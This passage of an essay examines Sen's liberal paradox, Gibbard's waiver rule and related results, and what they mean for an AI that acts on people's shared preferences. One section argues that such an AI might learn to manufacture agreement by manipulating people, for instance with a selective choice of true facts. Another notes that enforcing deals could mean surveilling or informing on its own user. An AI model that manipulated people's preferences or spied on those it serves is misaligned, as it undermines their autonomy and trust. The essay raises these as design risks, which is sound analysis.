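Rankings don't show how strongly people feel, so Blau compared strength by position. From best to worst, Prude ranks the states c (nobody reads), a (Prude reads), b (Lewd reads). His own choice is between c and a, and Lewd's is between c and b. Because a lies between c and b in Prude's ranking, his preference for c over b counts as stronger than his preference for c over a. In this sense, he minds Lewd's reading more than his own. Lewd ranks the states a, b, c. Because b lies between a and c, his preference for a over c, which concerns Prude's choice, counts as stronger than his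 preference for b over c, which concerns his own.

In the four-state case of Sen's proof, a cycle arises only if each person ranks their own pair between the two states in the other's pair. Person 1 agrees with every step of the cycle except person 2's choice of z over w, so she must rank the states w, x, y, z from best to worst, which puts her own pair, x and y, between w and z. By the same reasoning, person 2 must rank them y, z, w, x. No other rankings of these four states produce a cycle, apart from those that swap the letters within a pair.

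Such combinations are rare. With ties allowed, there are 75 ways to rank four states, so two people can rank them in 75 × 75 = 5,625 ways. Dougherty and Edward report in *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox* that Blau found only 4 of these cause a conflict. That is about 0.07 per cent, though the figure is low partly because most of the 5,625 combinations contain ties. Without ties, it is 4 out of 576 (0.7 per cent) for four states and 2 out of 36 (5.6 per cent) for the three states in the book example.

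Blau's condition doesn't carry over to three people with rights. Suppose person 1 decides between p and q, person 2 between r and s, and person 3 between t and u, and they rank the states like this, from best to worst:

| Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|
| u | q | s |
| p | r | t |
| s | u | q |
| t | p | r |
| q | s | u |
| r | t | p |

All three prefer u to p, q to r, and s to t. Their rights put p above q, r above s, and t above u. Together, these rankings form a cycle through all six states, although nobody cares more about another person's choice than about their own. Person 1, for example, objects to what the other two choose, but in her ranking only two states separate the options in each of their choices, the same number as separate her own p and q.

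The paradox still requires some meddling. Each person in a cycle must object to at least one choice that somebody else makes, because a person who agreed with every step would have circular preferences herself. But with three or more people the objections can be mild, so the paradox can arise even when everyone cares at least as much about their own life as about their neighbours' lives.

### Unconditional preferences

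Another restriction rules out wishes for one's own life that depend on what others do. Ana and Ben's rights conflicted even without the Pareto principle because she wanted her walls to match his and he wanted his to be different. If Ana liked blue and Ben liked white regardless of the other's choice, each would paint once and have no reason to repaint.

Allan Gibbard, who discovered this kind of conflict, responded by proposing that a person's choice prevail only if "he prefers its distinguishing feature unconditionally" (quoted in Suzumura 2007, *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*). This takes away a right when the preference behind it is conditional. One can instead leave the rights alone and ask what happens if everybody's preferences are unconditional.

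Dougherty and Edward distinguished a weaker and a stronger condition. Under the weaker one, a person's preference about her own matter stays the same whatever other people choose in theirs. If so, rights alone can't produce a cycle. Each time someone exercises a right, she changes only her own matter, and she changes it to an option she ranks higher in a fixed order. To return to the starting point, someone would have to switch back to an option she ranks lower, which she would never choose to do.

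The weaker condition doesn't prevent Sen's conflict. Suppose Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book. Prude unconditionally prefers not to read his, and Lewd unconditionally prefers to read his, yet both would rather that only Prude read than that only Lewd did. People can unanimously prefer one outcome to another that differs in several private features at once, and here the outcome both prefer goes against each person's preference about his own reading.

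The stronger condition rules that out. A person must prefer every state that has the feature she wants for herself to every state that lacks it, whatever else differs between them. Prude would then prefer "only Lewd reads" to "only Prude reads", because he doesn't read in the first and does in the second. If everyone prefers one state to another, the preferred state can't be worse for anyone in their own private matter, so shared preferences and rights never conflict over a feature. There are no cycles, with or without the Pareto principle. *On the possibility of Paretian liberalism* (2023) relates the condition that Dougherty and Edward proposed to a similar one, "self-supporting preferences", which was known by 1981 to be enough to avoid Sen's result.

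With two people, only one needs to meet the stronger condition. If Prude put his own reading first, he would no longer share Lewd's preference, and an AI would have no agreement to act on.

Hardly anyone can meet this condition for all possible states. Ana would have to prefer a flat with blue walls to one with white walls even if the blue one had no heating or running water. People don't care that much about the colour of their walls or about what they read, and someone who did would be showing an obsession rather than a love of liberty. The condition is more plausible if the available states differ only in small ways, or if the private matter is serious, such as whom to marry or whether to have an operation.

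The weaker condition is much more plausible for everyday choices, since most people who like blue walls like them whatever colour their flatmates' walls are. An AI that didn't require everyone's agreement for such choices would avoid the endless repainting. It would still need a way to handle preferences like the one Prude and Lewd share.

### How often random preferences conflict

Blau suspected that the conflict would become rarer as groups grew, and it does if only two people have rights. In the book example, each additional person must also prefer a to b for the preference to stay unanimous. If that is as likely as not, each additional person halves the chance of a conflict. With ten people besides Prude and Lewd, and all rankings drawn at random, the chance would be about 1 in 18,000.

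In a set of computer simulations from 2006, Dougherty and Edward found the opposite. Their program placed a group of people and 50 options at random on a square, and assumed that each person preferred the options closer to her own position. It then gave everybody the right to decide one or more pairs of options, chosen at random, and checked whether these rights and the group's unanimous preferences formed a cycle. They ran 500,000 trials for each combination of settings. The share of trials with a conflict was as follows:

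| People | 1 protected pair each | 10 pairs each | 20 pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 67.6% | 94.7% |
| 41 | 27.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 70.3% | 100% | 100% |

(The figures of 100 per cent are rounded.)

Dougherty and Edward conclude that the conflict is "highly probable", and these numbers suggest that a small town could hardly avoid Sen's paradox. In large groups, though, they find that most of the conflicts have little to do with unanimity. Groups of three were unanimous on an average of about 432 of the 1,225 pairs of options, while groups of 41 were unanimous on fewer than four. From that size upwards, they note, the conflict is mainly between the rights themselves. Sixty people with one pair each have 60 rights over only 50 options, so many options belong to several people's pairs, and a cycle forms easily.

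The program also assigned rights at random, whether or not they concerned private matters. Craven's *Liberalism and Individual Preferences* (1982) gives the example of a right to decide whether a neighbour is executed without trial. The logic of social choice applies to this right as it does to any other, but nobody would call it liberal. Many randomly assigned rights are of this kind, so it is unsurprising that they conflict.

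For both reasons, the table doesn't refute Blau. He was thinking about a clash between rights and unanimity, while the simulations added rights as they added people, and most of the resulting conflicts were between rights. An AI that serves a large population will rarely find a preference that everyone shares, at least if people's preferences vary as much as in these trials. Conflicts were less frequent when the program instead drew people from two clusters of similar people.

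Another of their simulations comes closer to Sen's idea of a private choice. Three people each have one private choice between two options, such as sleeping on their back or their belly, which gives eight possible states. Each person is decisive over any two states that differ only in her own choice. The program drew each person's ranking of the eight states at random, with all rankings equally likely. A conflict arose in 66.6 per cent of cases.

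Here too, rights alone produce most of the cycles. Each person has four protected pairs, one for each combination of the others' choices. That makes 12 pairs in total, which people can decide in 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely ways. In 2,234 of these, or 54.5 per cent, the rights alone form a cycle. Adding unanimous preferences raises the figure by only about 12 percentage points. If everyone's preferences about their own sleeping position were unconditional, in the weaker sense, rights alone would never form a cycle.

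Dougherty and Edward were surprised that the conflict became more likely when they added features that no individual controls, such as who is president, even though a smaller proportion of the pairs were then protected. This happens because each new yes-or-no feature doubles the number of settings in which the same private choices come up. When everything but the walls stays the same, a random pair of rankings for Ana and Ben gives a cycle one time in eight. With five more features there are 32 settings, and the chance of a cycle in at least one of them is 1 − (7/8)³², or about 99 per cent. But this calculation assumes that Ana's taste in walls under one president is independent of her taste under another, whereas someone who likes blue walls under one president will almost certainly like them under the next.

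The simulations therefore measure the share of possible combinations of preferences that cause the problem. This share is useful to someone designing an AI that has to work for any population, but it is weak evidence of how often the problem will arise in an actual one.

### Evidence about real people

As Saari and Petron point out, people make personal decisions every day, and these needn't cause problems for society. This could be because few people mind what others do in private, or because no existing institution asks everyone for their preferences about other people's private choices and then has to act on the answers. An AI that did ask might uncover many meddlesome preferences that currently have no effect.

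Experiments on paternalism give some idea of what an AI seeking everyone's agreement might find. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021), some participants decided which payment options others could choose from, including smaller payments that came sooner. They often removed these impatient options, even though they could have offered advice instead, and they believed that this was good for the choosers. They acted more as if they were holding others to their own ideals than protecting them from temptations that they themselves had trouble resisting. Their choices in the laboratory also predicted whether they supported real paternalistic policies.

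This result weakens the hope that meddlesome preferences exist only in invented examples such as Sen's prude. The choosers' payments had no effect on the people who set the options, so the choice was something like a private matter for the choosers, yet many participants interfered.

*Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen, Hermes and colleagues, 2023) found more restraint. In two large experiments, members of the American public could intervene when a stranger was about to choose against his or her own preferences because of a mistake about the options. A large majority intervened when they could do so by providing information, but only a minority did when it meant taking away the stranger's freedom to choose. The researchers estimated that about half of the participants cared mainly about the stranger's welfare, and that about a third were "libertarian paternalists", who want to help people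 choose well but leave the choice to them.

The two findings are compatible. In the second experiment the stranger had made a factual mistake that information could correct, but in the first the choosers may have been impatient, which information would not change. People may be more willing to take options away from someone when they disagree with his values than when they think he has made a factual mistake. Both experiments also concerned payments, and people tend to have stronger opinions about others' conduct when it involves sex, religion or obscene novels.

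Neither experiment shows how often Sen's conflict would arise. The conflict requires a person to object to someone else's choice and be willing to give up something in her own life to prevent it, as Prude would rather read the book himself than let Lewd read it. The participants only had to say what should happen to somebody else. A better test would ask people to rank combinations, such as "I read it and he doesn't" against "he reads it and I don't". The preferences collected in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, for instance that an AI should never swear, are about everybody's assistants, but they don't show what a person would give up to get her way about other people's assistants.

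### Respecting each other's choices

Craven made precise Sen's hope that people would come to respect each other's personal choices. He proposed treating liberalism as a feature of people's preferences instead of as a right in the rule for social choice. Carl is liberal towards Ruth about her reading if he prefers that she read the novel whenever she prefers to, and that she not read it whenever she would rather not, even if he thinks the book is trash.

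People can care strongly about others' freedom to make choices they dislike. Craven illustrates this with a milder version of the remark, attributed to Voltaire, about defending to the death another person's right to say what one disapproves of. In Craven's example, a man with 32 teeth prefers yellow socks to green, but would lose two teeth in a fight to protect a society in which his neighbour can choose his own. If the neighbour prefers green, the man ranks "green socks for him, 30 teeth for me" above "yellow socks for him, 32 teeth for me". An AI that needed the man's agreement therefore could not take away the neighbour's green socks.

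If people are liberal in Craven's sense, they side with each other on private matters. The Pareto principle and private choice then no longer conflict, and people agree more often. Craven also proved that if each person's attitudes are coherent taken separately, these attitudes never contradict one another or the parts of people's rankings they leave free.

That last condition can fail in ordinary circumstances. Suppose Ana wants her walls to match Ben's, Ben wants his not to match Ana's, and a third flatmate, Cleo, sides with each of them about their own walls. Their choices form a cycle, so however tolerant Cleo is, she can't have a consistent ranking that agrees with all of them. Craven gives a related example in which one person wants to agree with another, who always wants to disagree with him. Whatever rankings we propose for them, one of the two would want to change his. Respect for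 each other's choices therefore can't replace the requirement that people's wishes for their own lives be reasonably unconditional.

Respect is also different from altruism. Suppose Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book, and each does what the other would like best. Prude reads because Lewd enjoys that, and Lewd refrains because Prude prefers it. Both prefer this outcome to the one they would reach by choosing for themselves, but each has given the other control over his own reading. If they respected each other's choices instead, Lewd would read, Prude wouldn't, and neither would wish it otherwise.

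Altruism of this kind can also make institutions harder to design. In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) consider a designer who doesn't know what people want and seeks a procedure whose stable outcomes are always exactly the ones a given rule recommends. Suppose that people can rank the options in any strict order, that each person's fellows do whatever is best for her, and that the rule never selects an option when everyone prefers another. Then such a procedure exists only if the rule always picks the same person's favourite. With three or more self-interested people, a procedure can also exist for some rules that don't always favour one person. The theorem doesn't deal with private matters, so it bears on Sen's hope only by analogy.

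How many people have to become more respectful depends on the AI's rule. Under the duty rule, one person can be enough to break a cycle like Prude and Lewd's, because one dissenter ends the unanimity. Dietrich and List's empathetic committee member does the same for judgments. Under the requirement rule, one tolerant person makes no difference to Ruth, because everyone who objects to her novel has to drop their objections. Sen's hope is therefore quite realistic as a way to resolve his own paradox, at least in a large population, but much less promising as a way to remove the veto that one neighbour holds over another.

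### Would better-informed people meddle less?

An AI could act on what people would want after learning more and thinking longer, as in coherent extrapolated volition, rather than wait for them to become more tolerant. If Carl would stop objecting once he understood the matter properly, his present objection might not have to stop Ruth.

Better information should remove objections that rest on a mistake. Suppose Prude worries that the novel will make Lewd dangerous, and there is no evidence that novels do this. A better-informed Prude would stop worrying. He might also learn that Lewd greatly enjoys reading the novel and that this harms nobody. The experiments on paternalism suggest that many people want others to do well by their own standards, and such people have good reason to withdraw an objection when they learn that they had the facts wrong.

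It's less clear how information would affect an objection that rests on ideals. Carl may know exactly what is in the book, and all the facts about libel law, psychology and D. H. Lawrence, and still believe that obscenity degrades the reader. Thinking harder might lead him to give up this belief, but it might equally lead him to apply it more consistently and object to many of Ruth's other books as well.

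More knowledge also gives people more to object to. Most of Ruth's neighbours have no opinion about what she reads because they don't know what it is. A process that fully informed them about the world would tell them. Much of what we credit to tolerance is probably due to ignorance of other people's private lives.

The requirement rule would still have problems even if idealisation were very successful. If it removed 99 per cent of the objections in Ruth's town of 10,000, the chance that nobody objected to her novel would rise from almost zero to about 0.9. But in a city of a million people, the chance would still be almost zero. Idealisation would have to remove practically every objection, and the last objectors are likely to be those whose convictions depend least on the facts.

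The designer could guarantee tolerance by building it into the definition of an idealised wish, for example by stipulating that a wise person doesn't mind what her neighbours read. But the designer would then be ignoring meddlesome preferences that people would still hold after learning all the facts, while claiming to predict what those people would want. Any case for ignoring such preferences is better made openly, and shouldn't depend on a forecast of what Carl would think, which nobody can check.

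### Liberty that depends on tolerance

Suppose everyone in Ruth's town is happy for her to read what she likes. Christian List argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* that restricting preferences still doesn't easily resolve the paradox for anyone who agrees with Pettit that freedom can't depend on other people's goodwill. The restriction covers only what Ruth's neighbours happen to want. If the AI's rule would let them stop her once they changed their minds, she isn't free in this sense, even while she reads whatever she pleases.

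One doesn't have to accept Pettit's whole theory to find this persuasive. People usually want legal protection for their private lives because they can't be sure their neighbours will stay friendly, so a right that works only when nobody opposes it doesn't protect them when they need it.

Craven would reply that all rights are like this in the end. A group keeps its rights only as long as enough people want to maintain them, and loses them when the political process gives enough power to its opponents. The number of supporters needed depends on the rule. Under majority voting, Ruth needs roughly half the town to be liberal towards her, while under a dictatorship she needs only the dictator. He therefore rejected the idea that liberal rights can survive powerful opposition just because the rule for social choice includes them.

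This seems right as a description of politics, but it doesn't follow that all arrangements are equally insecure. A constitution that takes years to amend protects Ruth from a passing panic, whereas under the requirement rule she would lose her novel as soon as one neighbour objected to it. The rule that needs everyone's support makes her liberty more fragile than any other rule Craven's argument covers.

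A powerful AI might be an exception to his argument. If its program contained a private exemption and nobody could easily change the program, it could keep bringing Ruth her books after most of the town had turned against her. She would still depend on whoever could rewrite the program, and on the designer having defined her private sphere correctly, but a few hundred neighbours could not stop the books just by disapproving.

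### An AI that produces the agreement it needs

Relying on people to have harmonious preferences is riskier when the AI can influence those preferences. Under the requirement rule, an AI can do more when people disagree less. Training that rewards it for completing tasks may therefore also reward it for persuading people to agree, whether or not its developers intend this.

An AI could bring about agreement on Ruth's novel by persuading the objectors to mind their own business, which is roughly what Sen hoped for, or by persuading Ruth that she doesn't want the novel. Both methods remove the conflict from the rankings, so a test of agreement that uses only rankings can't distinguish between them. Persuading Ruth is also less work, because the town of 10,000 has about ten objectors on average, and the AI would have to persuade all of them for her to get the book.

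An AI that sought agreement with the least effort would also tend to make people more alike, because it is nearly always easier to change the few people who want something odd than the many who dislike it. People with unusual tastes would gradually lose them, even though nobody had outvoted or vetoed them.

A designer could guard against this by testing agreement against the preferences people held before the AI talked to them. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and this rule would hold Carl to his old disgust even after he had genuinely got over it. Another option is to let the AI inform people but not press them, the limit most participants in *Free to Fail?* set for dealing with a stranger. That limit is sensible, but a selective choice of true facts can be very persuasive. An AI trying to get Ruth to drop her request could tell her how long the novel is and what its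 harshest reviewers thought of it.

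## Giving up rights by agreement

People often get what they want by giving up a right. A tenant who signs a year's lease can't leave early, and in return the landlord can't evict her. Prude and Lewd could make a similar deal without either man becoming more tolerant. Both prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it, so Prude could promise to read it and Lewd could promise not to.

In 1974, Allan Gibbard built this idea into a rule for social choice. He appealed to a libertarian tradition of free contract in which a person's rights are his "to use or bargain away as he sees fit" (quoted by Suzumura). A *waiver* means giving up the exercise of a right in a particular case. Under Gibbard's rule, we work out from people's rankings when a right would do its holder no good, and then set the right aside without any actual bargaining.

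### Gibbard's rule

Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, sets out the definition in Gibbard's notation. In words, suppose Ana has a right to state x over state y, and prefers x. She loses that right if there is a state z, different from y, for which both of these are true:

- She likes z no better than y.
- Other people could lead the group from x to z by a chain of steps, each of which either exercises one of their own rights or follows a preference that everyone shares.

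In the book example, a means that Prude reads, b that Lewd reads, and c that nobody does. The rule works like this:

1. Prude has a right to c over a. If he used it, Lewd could use his own right to move from c to b. Prude likes b less than a, so his right lapses.
2. Lewd has a right to b over c. If he used it, the group could move on to a, which both men prefer to b, and Lewd likes a better than c. Nothing is worse for him than c, so his right stands.
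3. Lewd's right puts b above c, and the shared preference puts a above b. Nothing now ranks above a, so Prude reads the book.

As Geist points out, Prude does better this way. If both men insist on their rights, Lewd reads, which Prude likes least.

The words "different from y" matter for Lewd because Prude could move from a back to c, where Lewd started, and a chain that returns to its starting point doesn't count. Suzumura's reason is that someone who comes back to where she started still has her right and can use it again. In some other state, she might have no right that would help her.

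### Angelina, Edwin and the judge

Gibbard illustrated the rule with a story about marriage. Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would settle for the judge, who wants whatever she wants. Edwin would like to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. They rank the possibilities like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelina | she marries Edwin | she marries the judge | both stay single |
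| Edwin | both stay single | she marries Edwin | she marries the judge |

Edwin has a right to stay single rather than marry Angelina, and Angelina has a right to marry the willing judge rather than stay single. All three prefer her marrying Edwin to her marrying the judge, so this is another of Sen's cycles. If Edwin stayed single, Angelina would marry the judge, so under Gibbard's rule Edwin's right lapses and he marries her.

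If Edwin thought this over and proposed, nobody would say that he had lost his freedom, but under the rule he ends up married whether or not he proposes.

### Why the rule never produces a cycle

Gibbard proved that some social choice rule works for every combination of rankings, never chooses a state when everyone prefers another available one, and respects every right that hasn't lapsed. Each person has rights over her own private matter in every setting, which is much more than the single pair Sen asked for.

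To see why this is possible, suppose that unanimous preferences and surviving rights formed a cycle. We can treat it as a series of moves, each to a higher-ranked state, that returns to the start without repeating any other state. At least one move must exercise a right, because unanimous preferences alone can't form a cycle.

Suppose Ana makes more than one of the moves. Because her right survived, any state the others take the group to after her first move must be better for her than the state she moved from. So each of her moves starts from a better state for her than the previous one did. But the cycle eventually returns to the state where she made her first move, which can't be better than itself. So nobody moves more than once.

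Now suppose Ana moves exactly once, starting from y. The others brought the group to y from a state she likes better, so that step can't have been a unanimous preference and must have been an exercise of somebody else's right. The same reasoning applies to that person's move and to each earlier move around the cycle. Every step is therefore an exercise of a right, and each person changes her own private matter once without anyone changing it back, so the series can't return to where it began.

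The drawback is that the group's choice can depend on options it doesn't choose. With all three states available, Prude reads. If Lewd goes abroad and b is no longer possible, nobody can turn c into b, so Prude keeps his right and doesn't have to read. Karni proved that any rule that satisfies the Pareto principle and gives people rights like Gibbard's must sometimes behave this way, and worried that justice would become relative to the options available. In the book example this seems reasonable, because whether Prude should insist on his right depends on what Lewd can do next. That dependence also gives a reason for a pattern of choices that looked arbitrary earlier, in which the group picks c when only a and c are available, but a when b is available too.

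### Bedroom walls again

Gibbard's rule also ends the repainting that began when Ana wanted her walls to match Ben's and he wanted his to be different from hers. With the rankings given earlier, Ben loses his right to repaint when both rooms are white, and Ana loses hers when her room is blue and his is white. The rule permits either outcome, so an AI that followed it would still have to choose which flatmate to leave dissatisfied.

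The economist Jerry Kelly proposed that a person lose a right only if using it would eventually leave her worse off than before. He thought it too harsh to take the right away when she would end up just as well off. Suzumura proved that this change brings the impossibility back. Suppose Ana has no preference between the two ways their rooms can differ, and Ben has none between the two ways they can match. Whenever Ana repaints to match, Ben repaints to differ, and she ends up with a mismatch exactly as good as the one she started with. Under Kelly's version, both keep their rights, so the repainting never stops. Under Gibbard's version, they lose all these rights, so any combination of colours is acceptable.

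Suzumura had some sympathy for Gibbard's version, because people need a lot of information to use their rights in this system and shouldn't bother unless they gain by it. Gibbard's theorem is valid, but the impossibility returns under several changes that look like improvements. Suzumura found that it returned when he let a person keep a right if she could undo the damage with a later move. With three or more people, it returned even when he protected only unconditional preferences.

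Suzumura also objected to the results. Suppose Ana likes white walls whatever Ben has, and Ben likes blue whatever Ana has, but each cares more about imposing that taste on the other than about their own walls. Gibbard's rule gives Ana blue walls and Ben white ones. Both prefer this to each having their own favourite colour, but Suzumura found it "rather hard to swallow" because each has to live with a colour they dislike. It would be easier to accept if they had agreed to it.

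### Preference, advantage and consent

Prude ranks a over b, and he may also be better off without the right to refuse the book. Whether he would be better off depends on Lewd too, and would change if Lewd lost interest in reading it. Neither the ranking nor the benefit amounts to consent, because consenting is something Prude has to do. Similarly, a dentist has to ask before pulling a tooth, even if the patient wants his toothache to end and would be better off without the tooth.

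An AI that inferred waivers from rankings could start reading the novel aloud to Prude and, if he complained, tell him that he had already given up his right. An AI that asked would propose the deal to both men and wait for their answers. If both agreed, the two AIs would bring about the same state, but only the AI that asked would have Prude's permission.

Inferring waivers also gives people a reason to lie. In Karni's version of the marriage story, Angelina would rather stay single than marry the judge. If everyone tells the truth, Edwin stays single. But if Angelina claims she would rather marry the judge than stay single, Edwin's right lapses and she marries him, as she wants. Edwin can retaliate by claiming he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself. He then keeps his right, and unless Angelina goes back to telling the truth, she marries the judge, which is the worst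 outcome for both of them. Karni concludes that the result depends on people's personalities, what they know and how they negotiate.

Under Gibbard's rule, a threat can make a right lapse just as a lie can. Suppose Carl has a right to practise the trumpet at home, and prefers to play if Ruth reads her novel and to keep quiet if she doesn't. Ruth would rather have a quiet evening without the novel than read it to the sound of a trumpet. If she read, Carl would start playing and she would be worse off than before. Her right therefore lapses, and Carl stops her reading without having to play. An AI that asked Ruth would at least let her find out whether Carl would carry out his threat.

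If the AI asks for agreement and Prude declines the deal, the AI leaves Lewd reading, although both men prefer a to b. An AI that asks therefore can't follow the duty rule for every combination of preferences. Gibbard's rule, by contrast, never misses an outcome that everyone prefers, because it doesn't require anyone to agree first.

One possible reply is that the description of a social state should include how it came about. If Prude would rather let Lewd read the book than read it himself under a contract, then the two men don't both prefer the contract's outcome. This preserves the Pareto principle, but the AI can't infer from their rankings of the original three states whether they want a contract, so it would have to ask them that too.

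### Would Prude and Lewd sign?

Several writers thought free contract dissolved Sen's paradox. The economist James Buchanan argued that people can trade their rights, so a system of individual rights need not stop Prude and Lewd from reaching the outcome they both prefer. Alon Harel and Shmuel Nitzan defended the voluntary exchange of rights on similar grounds in 1987. The political theorist Brian Barry thought Sen's condition was opposed to the kind of liberalism that leaves people as free as possible to make their own choices. In *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985), Sugden argued that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading account of liberty and that Sen's later defence of it fails.

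Sen did not accept that contracts remove the problem. He complained that when personal rights and a unanimous preference form a cycle, Gibbard's rule always overrides a right. That is accurate, but the remaining rights still protect people from one another. For example, Lewd may take the book when nobody is reading it, even if Prude objects.

Sen also denied that preferring an outcome is enough reason to make a contract for it. Prude may wish that Lewd wouldn't read the book and still think that what Lewd reads is Lewd's business. Lewd may enjoy the thought of Prude's discomfort without wanting to arrange it.

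Defenders of exchange can answer that Prude and Lewd are free not to sign. If they want to sign, a rule that stops them looks paternalistic, since it protects them from their own considered wishes when no one else is harmed. This is a good defense of contracts that people actually make, but not of a rule that imposes a contract's terms on people who never agreed to them. Sen's objection is strongest against that kind of rule.

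Both sides could therefore accept an AI that carried out the deal if Prude and Lewd asked for it and left them alone if they didn't. They would still disagree about whether this resolves the paradox, because the two men may decline to sign and end up with an outcome they both like less than the deal.

### Keeping a promise to read

Suppose both men sign the contract. Once Prude has begun reading, he would still rather stop, because he ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". Sen thought this was a serious problem for the contract. The obvious reply is that most contracts require people to do things they would rather not do when the time comes. A decorator who has been paid in advance would also rather stay at home, and we don't think that makes his contract worthless.

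When there is only one copy of the book, Prude may not need a contract. If he puts the book down while Lewd is waiting for it, Lewd will get it. If Prude thinks one step ahead, he may keep reading, although he still has the right to stop. An AI could tell him what Lewd will do next. The endless handing back and forth described earlier assumes that neither man thinks this far ahead.

If each man has his own copy of the book, thinking ahead isn't enough to make them keep the agreement. Each does better by following his own taste whatever the other does, so each has a reason to break his promise even if the other keeps his. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

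Suzumura studied what happens when people can predict one another's plans as well as their actions. For example, Prude might plan to read his copy only if Lewd doesn't read his. If each man can predict how the other would respond, the outcome in which only Prude reads and the outcome in which only Lewd reads both become stable. Both men prefer the first, so they should find it easy to choose. The method fails for a pair like Ana and Ben when one wants to match and the other wants to differ, because no outcome is stable for both. An AI that Prude and Lewd both trusted could make their plans predictable by carrying out the plans for them.

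An AI could also make such deals much easier to make. Hardly anyone now signs a contract about a neighbour's reading, partly because finding a willing neighbour and agreeing on terms would take more effort than the deal is worth. Ruth's town of 10,000 people contains almost 50 million pairs of residents, and an AI that knew everyone's preferences could look for a deal in every pair and draft the contracts overnight. This would give people more ways to get what they want, but it would also lead them to bargain over private habits that nobody had thought of trading.

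Checking that people kept these promises would be harder than drafting them. Prude could show that he had read the book by answering questions about the plot, but Lewd couldn't show that he hadn't read it, since anyone can pretend not to know how a novel ends. To be certain, the AI would have to watch what Lewd read at home, at work and at his friends' houses. If the AI also fetched his books as his assistant, it would know without extra surveillance, but it would then be informing on the person it worked for.

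Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) considers what happens if Lewd breaks his promise and reads the book a week later. The state orders him to pay Prude a penalty. If he refuses, he goes to prison, and if he resists imprisonment violently enough, the state may kill him. The example is extreme, but it shows that enforcing a contract takes more than the agreement of the two people who signed it, because others have to decide that the promise is worth upholding by force.

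An AI could enforce the deal without the threat of prison by holding a deposit from each man and giving it to the other if the depositor broke his promise. But the AI would still have to watch both men. Someone who believes that Prude and Lewd should be free to make the deal can therefore consistently refuse to have the AI police it.

English law once took a middle course with promises to marry. Until Parliament abolished such suits in 1970, someone whose fiancé broke off an engagement could sue for damages, but no court would order the couple to marry. Edwin could change his mind under that approach if he was willing to risk paying damages, but he can't under Gibbard's rule, because the rule doesn't depend on his decision.

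### When a waiver should count

Prude needs to know what he is giving up and what he gets for it. If Lewd has already read the novel, or no longer wants to, Prude's promise gains him nothing. An AI that knows this shouldn't let him agree without knowing it too. But the facts a person needs may be private. To warn Edwin that Angelina would never actually marry the judge, the AI would have to reveal what she had told it in confidence. It could refuse to arrange the deal and give no reason, although Edwin might guess it.

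A waiver should also be free from pressure, which is harder to define. Basu (2007), in *Coercion contract and the limits of the market*, notes that the principle of free contract depends on knowing what is voluntary and what is coerced, and that economists have discussed this far less than philosophers and legal scholars. He looks for general rules, based only on people's welfare, about when we may override a contract. A designer who relies on waivers needs such rules, because both parties can agree even when one of them had no real choice.

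One way to test whether Ruth's promise to give up the novel should bind her is to ask why Carl plays the trumpet. If he would practise every evening anyway, she is just deciding how to live with a musical neighbour. If he plays only to make her stop reading, he is using his right as a threat, and her promise shouldn't bind her. This test requires information about Carl's motives, which a ranking of states doesn't contain. It also leaves hard cases, such as Gibbard's version, in which Angelina would marry the judge for her own sake and so isn't threatening Edwin, even though he feels pressured.

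The AI's own rules can create pressure too. With a private exemption, Ruth can read her novel whatever Carl says, so she has no reason to accept a deal unless she prefers it to reading the novel. Under the requirement rule, she starts without the novel and needs his permission to read it, so he can ask for something in return. A contract signed in that position is weak evidence of how much she values her freedom to read, which is why waivers work best when people already have the rights they are asked to give up.

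It is less clear whether people should be able to change their minds. If Prude can withdraw at any moment, he keeps control over his own reading, but Lewd can't rely on him and might not agree to the deal. If Prude can never withdraw, the AI might have to force him to read a book he has come to hate. The agreement could instead run one chapter at a time, with each man free to leave at the end of a chapter, so that neither would lose much if the other left. The case for letting people withdraw is much stronger when a promise affects a whole life, such as a promise to marry or to give up a religion.

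Some rights may be too important for anyone to give up. Most legal systems don't let people sell themselves into slavery, however well informed and willing they are. *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2011) formally represents both rights that people can give up and rights that they can't. A designer may want to make the right to some private choices inalienable, so that no neighbour can bargain for them. But once two people have decisive rights that they can't waive, Sen's theorem applies again.

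## Leaving some preferences out of the test of agreement

A designer who won't let people bargain away their private choices can still escape Sen's conflict by weakening the Pareto principle. The AI would respect everyone's rights and act on what everyone wants, but it would ignore certain preferences when working out what that is. For instance, if it ignored Lewd's wish to see Prude read the book, the two men would no longer count as sharing a preference, and the cycle would lose a step.

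Somebody then has to decide which preferences the AI ignores. Sen's own suggestion was to leave it to the people who hold them.

### Lewd withholds a preference

Sen wrote in 1976 that protecting even a minimum of liberty may mean leaving parts of people's rankings out of some decisions, and that "in some cases even the persons in question may agree with this" (quoted by Suzumura). Each person would have a full ranking and would choose which parts of it she wants society to count. Under Sen's *conditional Pareto principle*, a shared preference settles the social ranking only if everyone wants it counted. The paradox remains if people want all their preferences counted, because this is then the ordinary Pareto principle, and the principle never applies if they want none counted.

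Suppose Lewd is willing to withhold some of his preferences. He ranks the states a (Prude reads), b (Lewd reads), c (nobody reads). His own right puts b above c, and Prude's puts c above a, so the two rights together give the order b, c, a. Lewd goes through his preferences and keeps only those that agree with this order:

- He withholds his preference for a over b.
- He withholds his preference for a over c.
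- He keeps his preference for b over c.

The preference for a over b no longer counts as unanimous, so nothing ranks above b, and Lewd reads the book. Suzumura found that the outcome is the same if Prude withholds the preference instead.

Lewd would still enjoy the thought of Prude struggling through the novel, but he thinks that what Prude reads is Prude's business. He doesn't have to become more tolerant in Craven's sense, which would mean changing what he wants. Lewd's restraint leaves him with his second choice and Prude with his last. Still, Prude loses only his influence over what Lewd reads, and he doesn't have to read anything himself.

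### One liberal is enough

In a 1978 paper reconstructing a result of Sen's, Suzumura calls a person a *liberal* if the preferences she wants counted all fit into one ordering that also contains everybody's preferences over their own protected pairs. Sen proved that a single liberal can restore consistency for the whole group.

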